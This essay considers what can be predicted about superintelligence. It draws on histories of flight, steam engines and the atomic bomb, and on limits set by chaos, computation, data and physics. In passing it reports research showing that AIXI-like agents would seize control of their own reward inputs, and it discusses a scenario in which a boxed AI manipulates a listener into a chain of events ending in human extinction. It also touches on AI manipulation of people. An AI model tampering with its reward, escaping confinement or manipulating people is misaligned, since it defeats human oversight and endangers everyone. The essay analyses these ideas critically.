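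In 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that the flight of birds did not prove that people could fly, because a machine twice as long, wide and high has eight times the weight but only four times the wing area. His arithmetic was right, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying about 41% faster if its engine is powerful enough. People who mock Newcomb tend to leave out that he limited his doubts to the materials and knowledge of his day.

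*The New York Times* made a mistake closer to the subject of superintelligence when it used evolution to predict engineering progress. On 9 October 1903, after Samuel Langley's machine had fallen into the Potomac, an editorial considered how long birds might have needed to evolve wings and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in "one million to ten million years". The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. Wilbur had told Orville in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and he later said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

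### Steam

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley in the English Midlands. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Natural philosophers had established in the previous century that air exerts pressure, though historians are unsure how much of their research Newcomen knew. No one at the time knew how much work a given amount of heat could produce.

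Engineers improved the steam engine by measuring its performance. In the 1760s, James Watt noticed how much steam went into reheating the cylinder after cold water had cooled it. He made his major improvement by moving the condensation into a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. Mine owners cared about how much water they could raise with a bushel of coal, and from 1811 those in Cornwall published monthly figures that let them compare engines.

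The French engineer Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. That was 112 years after Newcomen's engine and, as Centauri Dreams' *The Technological Indispensability Hypothesis* (2020) notes, about fifty after Watt's later designs. Carnot asked, as others often had, whether steam engines could go on improving indefinitely or had "an assignable limit". He imagined an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from a cold place to a hot one. If another engine working between the same two temperatures got more work out of the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse, put back all the heat it had used, and still have work left over. Carnot ruled this out as perpetual motion. He concluded that no engine of any design can beat the ideal one, and that the ideal engine's performance depends only on the two temperatures.

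An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ is the temperature of the hot side and T₂ that of the cold side, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and cooling water at 20°C (293 kelvin), the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Newcomen's engines turned less than 1% of the heat of their coal into work, so there was room for enormous but not unlimited improvement at those temperatures. For more than a century, nobody who built steam engines could have known what the limit was.

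Carnot reached his conclusion while wrongly believing that heat was a fluid that passed through an engine without being used up. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, corrected this. The limit survived because it depended only on a principle that applied to all engines, whatever their details.

A missing theory can also hold back invention. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives the example of the electrical relay, a switch that lets one circuit control another. Inventors knew the basic idea of a relay in the 1820s and thought of a programmable mechanical computer a few years later, but nobody built computers from relays until the twentieth century. The article attributes the delay to the lack of a good theory of computation. That may be part of the reason, but Konrad Zuse seems to have designed the programmable relay computer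 he completed in Berlin in 1941 without knowing Alan Turing's theoretical work.

### The atomic bomb

Physicists had a good theory of nuclear reactions before anyone had a bomb, and they used it to settle a question that was too dangerous to test by experiment. Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, prints an interview with Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the idea "incredibly unlikely".

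Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946. The reaction can spread only if the hot region produces energy faster than it loses it. Hot electrons in the air give off radiation, and most of that energy escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that the nuclei would react practically whenever they collided. They wrote in their summary that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. At the most dangerous temperature, the losses exceeded the gains by a factor of only about 1.6. But a fission bomb would have had to use up about 1.5 million kilograms of nuclear material to heat enough air to that temperature. The bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, contained about 6 kilograms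 of plutonium.

Cegłowski opens his talk with this episode because he thinks AI developers cannot make any such calculation. He makes the physicists' calculation sound a little more secure than it was. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the 1946 report came thirteen months after the test, and that he has seen only references to a 1943 version. The report ends by recommending more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew. But Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain, and that on the day of the test he worried only that the bomb would fizzle.

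Later physicists confirmed the result. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans if they contained twenty times their actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb had a yield of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded had a yield of about 50 megatons.

However, weapon designers with good theory could still be surprised. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. They knew the laws of physics well enough, but they left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb's fuel. They had assumed it would contribute almost nothing. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

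### Building and predicting

Newcomen's steam engine and the Wrights' airplane are good evidence that people can build a machine without a theory of how it works. Our lack of understanding of intelligence therefore does not, by itself, show that we cannot build a superintelligence. That conclusion needs a further argument, such as a reason to think that gradient descent will stop producing new abilities.

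Saying what a machine will never do is much harder. Carnot and Bethe could do it because they knew laws that applied to every engine or to any mass of hot air. The Wrights had no such law for wings, so they relied on measurement, from which they learned about the wings they had tested and others like them. Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that anyone can predict the powers of a superintelligence, and their examples suggest that its builders might be unable to.

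Most of what developers know about the limits of an AI system comes from testing it. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was probably not yet capable of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for more research. This conclusion was about as cautious as the 1946 report's, but it was based only on trials of one model. The 2014 article *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* describes the general problem that testing and formal verification apply only to particular existing systems, so they give no foresight about later ones.

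Cegłowski is therefore right that nuclear physicists had something AI developers lack. They had a theory of how nuclear reactions work, which did not involve an account of origins. Similarly, Carnot did not need to know where heat on Earth comes from, and the Wrights did not need to know how birds evolved. A stronger objection to reasoning about superintelligence would be that we have no theory of how a system's abilities depend on its design and training.

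### Two arguments for understanding first

John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, thought that AI researchers should start with the minds that already exist. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) argued that it would be "extraordinarily useful" to characterise the programs that evolution built into the brain. His iron law is that any program that improves your thinking in one area will worsen it elsewhere. If so, general intelligence has no master algorithm and will not simply appear when computers have enough transistors.

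Tooby thought evolution had made humans intelligent by bundling together many "idiot savants", programs that are each brilliant in one area, such as spatial relations or other people's emotions, and useless elsewhere. Combining them is the difficult engineering. Something has to recognise which problems each program is good for, translate between programs that store information differently, and decide which one takes priority when they conflict. Tooby had experienced such a conflict halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, when his terror of falling competed with his need to reach safety. Natural selection could solve the problems of combining programs because it acted on whole animals, with all their programs running together.

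Tooby's view has done badly as a forecast of how engineers would make progress. AI companies trained ever larger networks on ever more data, without cataloguing the programs of the human mind, and the same network now writes essays, programs computers and does mathematics. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) observes that nobody explicitly designed or planned the mathematical abilities of current models. Many large models contain sub-networks called experts, only a few of which are active at a time. This looks a little like Tooby's bundle, but training, rather than engineers, determines what each expert handles. Tooby never said that understanding the brain was indispensable, and he may still be right that it would be useful.

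Deutsch went further in a 2012 essay carried by the Oxford Martin School, arguing that developing AGI is "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". In his view, people are distinctive because they create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. This is Karl Popper's theory of how knowledge grows, and Deutsch thought that without it nobody could even begin to specify what an AGI must do. He compared hoping to build an AGI from a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas with hoping to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours.

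Deutsch was nevertheless optimistic that the missing idea would be simple. He reasoned that humans have the ability and apes do not, so the information needed for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore found it plausible that a single idea stood between us and AGI, though he did not know which of the differences mattered or why they spread. His argument is weaker if, as Henrich and Vinding argue, much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from accumulated culture, because the genes would then hold only part of the information.

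Later results have weakened Deutsch's comparison with the humours. Developers train language models on examples and rewards, much as he described, and in 2026 those models solved open problems in mathematics that professionals had failed to solve for decades. His claim about explanations is harder to assess. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said after the company announced its results that its model Astra was not building new branches of mathematics. Schneier on Security likewise finds that models have not yet produced conceptually new theories, but predicts that they will, probably sooner rather than later. The results do not refute this part of Deutsch's argument, because settling someone else's conjecture is different from deciding what is worth explaining.

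More recently Deutsch has argued that people cannot test for AGI as they would test software. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he was responding to a test that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed for a future model called GPT-8. Deutsch thinks we know people are general intelligences because of their histories, which they shape by choosing what matters to them. Most of the evidence AI companies publish therefore does not challenge his position. The position is also less useful for arguing against AI risk, since a machine could be very dangerous without meeting Deutsch's standard for being a person.

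### Reasoning about machines that nobody can build yet

The engineer Eric Drexler coined the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of machines that known physical law allows but that nobody yet has the tools to build. In Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), his example is space rockets. Early in the twentieth century, nobody could build a large aerospace vehicle, but physicists understood rocket propulsion and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure. People who had studied the question were therefore confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

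The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the central calculation in 1903. The speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. To reach orbit, a rocket must gain about 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start out about 8.5 times as heavy as it finishes, which is difficult but possible. If gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, the ratio is about 12,000, which is hopeless. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counts 41 years from Tsiolkovsky's paper to the first rocket in space, and 19 years from Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communication satellites to a working one. Epoch AI admits that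 it picked these cases to make its point and that the failures might look much worse if we could see them all.

The method has rules to prevent unsupported claims. Phoenix quotes Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a book on machines that would build things atom by atom. In it, Drexler rejects any design that needs materials stronger than those described by accepted physical models. He aims only to find "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices", that is, to show that machines at least that good are possible.

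Even a careful lower bound on what a technology could do can leave its feasibility and timing uncertain. A critic in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* grants that Drexler's designs do not obviously break physical laws, but sees other difficulties with them. Open Philanthropy found little consensus about whether such manufacturing is feasible or when anyone might develop it. Hanson admires *Nanosystems* and thinks little in it is likely to be very wrong, but in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* he complains that its method gives little indication of how soon a capability will arrive. Drexler's conclusions would be equally true if the technology took centuries to develop, and Hanson himself guessed it would take one to three centuries.

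Applying the method to minds is harder because nobody has an equation that relates a mind's design to its abilities in the way Tsiolkovsky's relates a rocket's fuel to its speed. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* tries to get round this with AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every universe that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to the simpler ones, updates those weights as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it in full, but researchers can prove things about finite versions. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of agents like AIXI would seize control of their own inputs to get the greatest possible reward. A year later Bill Hibbard showed that an agent could avoid this if, among other conditions,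 its goals referred to its internal model of the world.

These results are about machines that do not exist, and proving them did not require an account of how human general intelligence arose. They apply only to agents that fit the definitions, and showing that a trained neural network is close enough to such an agent takes separate evidence. They also cover only what the agent would try to do, not how much it could achieve.

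Another approach is to treat the human mind as a component that we already know works. Hanson says that Drexler inspired him to study ems, which are software copies of human brains. If engineers could copy a brain accurately enough, the copy should think as the original does, whether or not anyone understood how. They could then run it faster or make many copies. If the brain is ordinary matter and computers are fast enough, this gives a lower bound on what machines could do, but we can't infer from it what a mind with a better design could do.

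To make such reasoning more concrete, Epoch AI suggests that forecasters pick a particular technology, state their assumptions about the AI systems working on it, such as their number and speed, and estimate how long development would take. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. The AI in such a study need not be superintelligent, because if a billion systems as good as the best human experts could develop some technology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

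This estimate gives a lower limit on what a superintelligence could achieve but no upper limit, because smarter systems might succeed even where the billion experts could not. An upper limit would have to come from a law that applies to every possible design, as Carnot's applies to every heat engine.

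## Limits that would bind any intelligence

Some laws of mathematics and physics apply to every possible reasoner, whether it evolved, came out of gradient descent or arose in some way nobody has thought of. These laws constrain claims about godlike powers, so it is wrong to complain that nothing does.

### Chaos

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. If it could also do the calculations, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no real intelligence could do this, however much computing power it had. Many systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors in a forecast grow exponentially, and every measurement has some error.

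Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. Two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance apart, bounce off its curved surface in slightly different directions and drift apart on the way to the next disk. If the disks have radius R and are at least L apart, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the gap grows at least fivefold per bounce. At that rate, a gap the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, so one ball could hit the centre of a disk while the other missed it.

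Placing the ball more precisely doesn't avoid this limit, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed and direction less certain. The limit of about 12 bounces therefore applies to any player. Someone who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict three or four bounces, so the best possible machine could predict only three or four times as many.

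Better measurement helps so little because the errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors grow tenfold per time step, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 1. If the first measurement is off by e, the forecast lasts log₁₀(1/e) steps. An error of one in a million gives six steps, and a measurement a million times better gives only twelve. Reaching twenty-four steps would require a measurement a trillion times better still.

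Weather is the standard real example of chaos. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of useful simulation at about ten days, after which a place's historical averages give better forecasts. In some chaotic systems, such as weather, the statistics remain predictable even when individual events do not, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In others, the statistics also change unpredictably.

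Chaos rules out some of the powers people ascribe to a superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with nanofactories that can kill everyone. The article calls such plans ridiculous because the outcome would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain.

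Any intelligence may struggle to predict a human brain precisely for long. Neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts estimates that when they do, even a perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. Heninger and Johnson think this could make it harder for a superintelligence to control people precisely over long periods. It offers less protection against ordinary manipulation, because swindlers and cult leaders manipulate people without simulating their neurons. AI Impacts acknowledges that it has not compared its argument with the most effective brainwashing people have achieved.

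Chaos might also weaken Hanson's argument from software copies of brains. If neurons amplify the random motion of molecules, a programmer may have to simulate the molecules too. AI Impacts lists estimates of the computing power needed to model a brain, which range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second, depending mostly on how much detail matters. But a copy does not have to make the same choices as the original to be as clever, just as identical twins can both be good chemists without thinking the same thought at the same moment.

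### Steering instead of predicting

Good pinball players beat bad ones even though nobody can predict the ball's path through a dozen bounces. Heninger explains that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that earns many points and returns the ball to them.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a forum post, generalises this reply. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but shaking its support fast enough holds it upright. An engineer who does this can say where the pendulum will be in an hour without predicting how it would have swung on its own. Such control requires continual intervention, though. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require them to adjust their actions every day.

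The post also argues that arguments from chaos often prove too much. If chaos made it impossible to plan well, humans couldn't plan well either, yet we have put people on the Moon. A critic has to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, leaving only chaos for a cleverer mind to work on. According to the post, there is no good reason to believe that. The pinball calculation doesn't provide one, because it concerns a task that everyone is bad at, and an opponent would do better to choose a different task.

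### Computation

Computer scientists can sometimes prove a lower bound, a minimum amount of work that any method of solving a problem requires. For instance, putting three numbered cards in order takes three comparisons in the worst case, because the cards can start in six different orders and two comparisons, each with two possible results, can distinguish only four. By the same reasoning, a million cards need at least about 18.5 million comparisons, whoever sorts them. But this bound applies only to methods that compare cards. Dealing the cards into piles by their digits requires no comparisons between cards and can be faster.

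Two results from November 2026 set limits of this kind on much harder problems. One concerns multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of the work computers do when they run a neural network. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. Researchers look for the smallest exponent ω such that some method needs only about n^ω operations when n is very large. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain that ω cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries and a computer must write them all down.

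*OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) traces the history from 1969, when Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to about 2.81, and over the following decades researchers lowered it to just above 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by one of its models, with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method. On 24 November the company released a proof that no method can do better, which rules out the old conjecture that the exponent is 2. An exponent of 2 would have made multiplying two matrices hardly slower than writing them out, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims,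 and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns each takes a trillion operations by the schoolbook method and a billion at the new exponent. It would have taken 100 million if the conjecture had been true, and no superintelligence will reach that figure. But the same research shows that the best human experts had remained well short of the limit for fifty years, and that a machine then reached it in one autumn.

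The other result, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n matrix, each is a sum of n! products, which for n = 20 is about 2.4 billion billion. Standard shortcuts make the determinant easy to compute. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the best known method for the permanent, using only addition and multiplication, takes work that keeps doubling as the matrix grows. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method of this kind exists. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released one within hours. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, describes the central result of Anthropic's paper as a lower bound that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

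As with the cards, the bound covers only certain operations. A real computer can also manipulate the individual bits of a number. Gil (2026) points out in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* that a fast method using bits might still exist, although nobody can see how they would help. Whether one exists is tied to the open question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

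Even where a lower bound applies, it may matter little in practice. Most bounds describe how hard it is to get exact answers in the worst case, as problems become very large. An engineer with a billion-row matrix that is mostly zeros can skip the zeros. In 2004 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed that a computer can quickly approximate the permanent to any desired accuracy if the matrix has no negative entries. Nobody knows a fast method that finds the shortest route for every set of cities, but in 2006 a team found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a circuit and proved that no shorter one exists. A superintelligence that wanted to build a better battery or win an election would seldom need the exact answer to the hardest version of a mathematical problem.

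### Knowledge

Some facts can be learned only by observation. If you estimate how often a coin lands heads from a record of n tosses, the typical error is about 0.5/√n, which is five percentage points for 100 tosses and half a point for 10,000. From 100 tosses, nobody can tell a coin that lands heads 50% of the time from one that does so 51% of the time. A reader with a background in statistics raised this limit in a comment on Kaura's *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post about superintelligence. The reader added that trying to learn too much from a fixed set of data soon produces false patterns.

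Collecting more data takes time. Researchers who want to know whether a drug improves survival after five years may have to wait five years. They can wait less if they find an early sign that predicts survival, but they need data to show that the sign is reliable. Kaura, who thinks superintelligence is a serious danger, grants that the physical world is slow and that the case for explosive growth would need some complicated assumptions.

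A more intelligent researcher could spend less time waiting for experiments by choosing more informative ones, running many at once and finding results that others had missed in old data. Where the laws are well understood, calculation can replace an experiment. Bethe, for example, calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air. Kaura doubts that any mind could infer the whole universe from a single pebble, but expects good inference to go much further than we can foresee. The need for experiments is therefore a better argument against a takeoff lasting days than against one lasting decades.

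### Thinking ten thousand times faster

All these limits could hold even if humans were close to the best possible intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we are nowhere near it. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on their book's website, starts with speed. A transistor can switch a billion times a second, while they say even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. If it takes a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could do the work of a million successive spikes each second, 10,000 times as many as a neuron. At that rate, a year of human thought would take about 53 minutes.

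The figure of a thousand is an assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it generous, but it covers only the signal a neuron sends, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no consensus about how long that computation takes, but would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in sequence. The machine's speed advantage is inversely proportional to the total number of sequential switches. If the whole process took 100,000, the machine would be 100 times as fast as a person, and at ten million it would have no advantage. Some neurons also fire several hundred times a second, which would reduce the ratio by a small factor.

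The calculation is meant to illustrate what physics permits, not to forecast how fast a real AI would run. It assumes purpose-built hardware, whereas a program running on ordinary chips spends much of its time moving data. It also doesn't address the quality of the AI's thinking. But because it depends on measurements of neurons and transistors, it would be equally sound no matter how or when humans acquired their brains.

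Thinking faster would not speed up discovery by the same factor. Suppose a research project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments, and the two cannot overlap. Someone who thinks 10,000 times as fast still has to wait just as long for the experiments, so the project takes slightly more than a tenth of the original time. To speed it up more than tenfold, they would need fewer or quicker experiments.

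### Learning from human experts

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala asks what psychologists have learned about how people become experts, and then how a machine could improve on that process. He doesn't mention evolution, because he needs to know how expertise works now, not how people came to be capable of it. This contradicts the objection's implication that nobody can use the human example this way without explaining how human intelligence arose.

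Sotala treats skill as the ability to predict which actions will achieve a goal. In the research he reviews, experts do this mainly with mental representations, which are patterns built up through practice that let them recognise a situation and know what to expect next. In one of his examples, a fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but the water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant sensed something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he had not known existed. The lieutenant credited extrasensory perception, but Sotala attributes the decision to expectations formed from experience with kitchen fires, which this fire violated.

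People develop such skill only with practice and clear feedback, and only in domains that contain stable patterns. One survey that Sotala cites found real expertise among weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, but not among stockbrokers, parole officers or intelligence analysts, who may never learn whether a given judgment was right. An AI would face the same conditions. If nobody can predict a share price from the available evidence, more practice will not help a machine do it.

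When experts meet something unfamiliar, they also have to imagine how it might unfold. Sotala uses a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to gauge how much people can gain from doing this well. Tetlock scored volunteers on political questions, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. Scores run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer, and always saying 50% gets 0.5. In the first year the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37, equivalent to giving the actual outcomes probabilities of 65% and 57%. By the end of the second year the best forecasters scored 0.07, equivalent to 81%. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

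People with ordinary brains, and usually no special knowledge of the subject, could forecast about three times as far ahead as other volunteers. Tetlock also found that accuracy fell towards chance for events three to five years away. This looks like a limit on prediction, though it might apply only to humans. Sotala thinks an AI could predict further ahead by investigating many possible causes of an event at once without losing track of the whole, which people find difficult. He concludes that the limits on prediction are real, but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and that we cannot rule out this happening quickly.

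His argument assumes that a machine's expertise would be built from roughly the same parts as ours. If a machine worked in an entirely different way, we could infer less about its weaknesses from the human evidence. That evidence would still support his main conclusion, which requires only that one route to superhuman ability exist.

### What holds brains back

Physics also explains why brains are not much better than they are. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, packing in more and smaller neurons could improve a brain, but neurons become unreliable when they are too small. A neuron sends signals by opening tiny valves called ion channels, which random heat can open by accident. A large nerve fibre has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated with his colleagues that in fibres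 about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres in the brain already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

Making the brain bigger causes other problems. Signals have further to travel. Thicker fibres carry them faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Laughlin doubts there is a hard limit to what a brain can do, but he expects each further improvement to take more resources and achieve less.

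These limits apply to anything made of neurons. Computer chips face similar trade-offs between noise and energy, but Scientific American notes that engineers can abandon a design and start again, whereas evolution has to work with parts half a billion years old. The laws of physics also leave a lot of room to make chips more energy-efficient. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Recent AI chips perform roughly a trillion operations per joule. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, Landauer's limit would allow about 300,000 times as many operations per joule.

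This partly explains why human brains stopped growing. We do not know which of these constraints mattered most to our ancestors, but none would apply to a machine in the same form.

### The no-free-lunch dispute

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more abstract argument that superintelligence is impossible. In a 2017 essay, now on his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which concern methods of searching for something, such as the best design for a wing. All methods that never check the same place twice, including random search, perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the places searched, with each way counted equally. A method that does better than average on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

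A small example shows why. Three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and you may open two of them to look for a 1. Opening the first and second boxes succeeds in six of the eight possible arrangements, and so does opening the first and third. No strategy can do better, because opening one box gives you no information about the others.

But suppose the first two boxes always match in our world. Only the arrangements 000, 001, 110 and 111 are then possible. Opening the first and second boxes succeeds in two of the four, while opening the first and third succeeds in three. The theorem doesn't rule out an advantage for someone who notices this pattern, because it also counts arrangements that never occur. The real world has many such patterns, such as dropped objects falling and children resembling their parents.

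Hoel concedes that the theorems don't take into account how likely each problem is, so he relies instead on what he calls a no-free-lunch principle. He supports it mainly with an analogy from biology. He argues that no single organism could withstand heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas, all at once. Nobody could build such a creature, even though we can define it. He thinks the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, tells funny stories, bluffs at poker, factors enormous numbers and plans to take over the world. He adds that even if a good generalist existed, specialists would outcompete it.

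Kaura thinks the analogy better supports the other side, because humans working together have come close to being that superorganism. A tardigrade can survive things that would kill us, but people can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to. We make tools instead of evolving the tardigrade's toughness or the orca's jaws, and a general AI could likewise use a specialist program whenever it needed to factor a large number. One of Hoel's readers replies more simply that the theorems have not stopped humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

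Kaura also argues that if mental abilities traded off against each other, people who were good at one would tend to be bad at others, whereas the general factor shows the opposite. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some brains may have more resources for every ability, just as rich people tend to have both bigger houses and better cars although nobody can spend the same pound on both. Trade-offs certainly exist, and a mind at the limit of what is possible could improve in one respect only by getting worse in another. But Hoel would have to show that humans are already near that limit. A superintelligence only has to beat the best humans in nearly every domain, as programs already do in chess.

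In a later update to the essay, Hoel accepts that a single AI can do well at many different tasks and expects human-equivalent AI within his lifetime, but he still believes that true superintelligence is impossible. That position is hard to defend with a principle about trade-offs, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the trade-offs became insurmountable just above human level.

### How much room is left

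Being much cleverer than humans might still bring little extra power. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that intelligence matters most for short-term tasks, where detailed prediction is possible, and less for long-term ones, where everyone must rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, people with specialised AI tools might be able to compete with a superintelligence at running a company or a country.

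AI Impacts suggests another explanation for the Swedish figures: chief executives and politicians also need qualities such as charisma, and the people chosen for these qualities are not always the cleverest. It accepts that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains where events are chaotic, but thinks that humans with narrow AI would probably still lose, because humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson likewise have no doubt that many tasks could be done much better than humans do them.

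A superintelligence could not forecast the weather on a particular day next year, multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4, or learn the result of an experiment from data that do not contain it. It could still think thousands of times faster than a person, run thousands of copies of itself, and outperform the best experts wherever there are patterns to learn. Or it could be only modestly better than we are. These limits allow both extremes and everything between them, and only evidence about particular machines can narrow the range.

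## What superhuman game programs show about prediction

Chess programs have been better than any human for decades, and thousands of recorded games show by how much, so chess is a good place to test what people can predict about an opponent smarter than themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares use it this way in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website. You could not predict the moves of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, unless you were as good at chess as it is, but you could easily predict that it would beat you. They expect that as an AI acting in the world gets smarter, it will likewise become easier to predict that it will reach its goal, even as its actions become harder to predict.

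You can be confident that Stockfish will win while being unsure of every move it will make, even though the moves determine the result. Its chance of winning is an average over the moves it might make, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose you think it will choose one of five moves, and that it would win 99% of the time after any of them. Then its chance of winning is 99%, and finding out which move it chose will not change that.

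A move that looks like a blunder is a harder case. If Stockfish gives up its queen for no reason you can see, you have probably missed something, even though your own analysis suggests that it is now losing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that you know the rules of chess but not all their consequences, and that a surprising move from a better player is evidence about those consequences.

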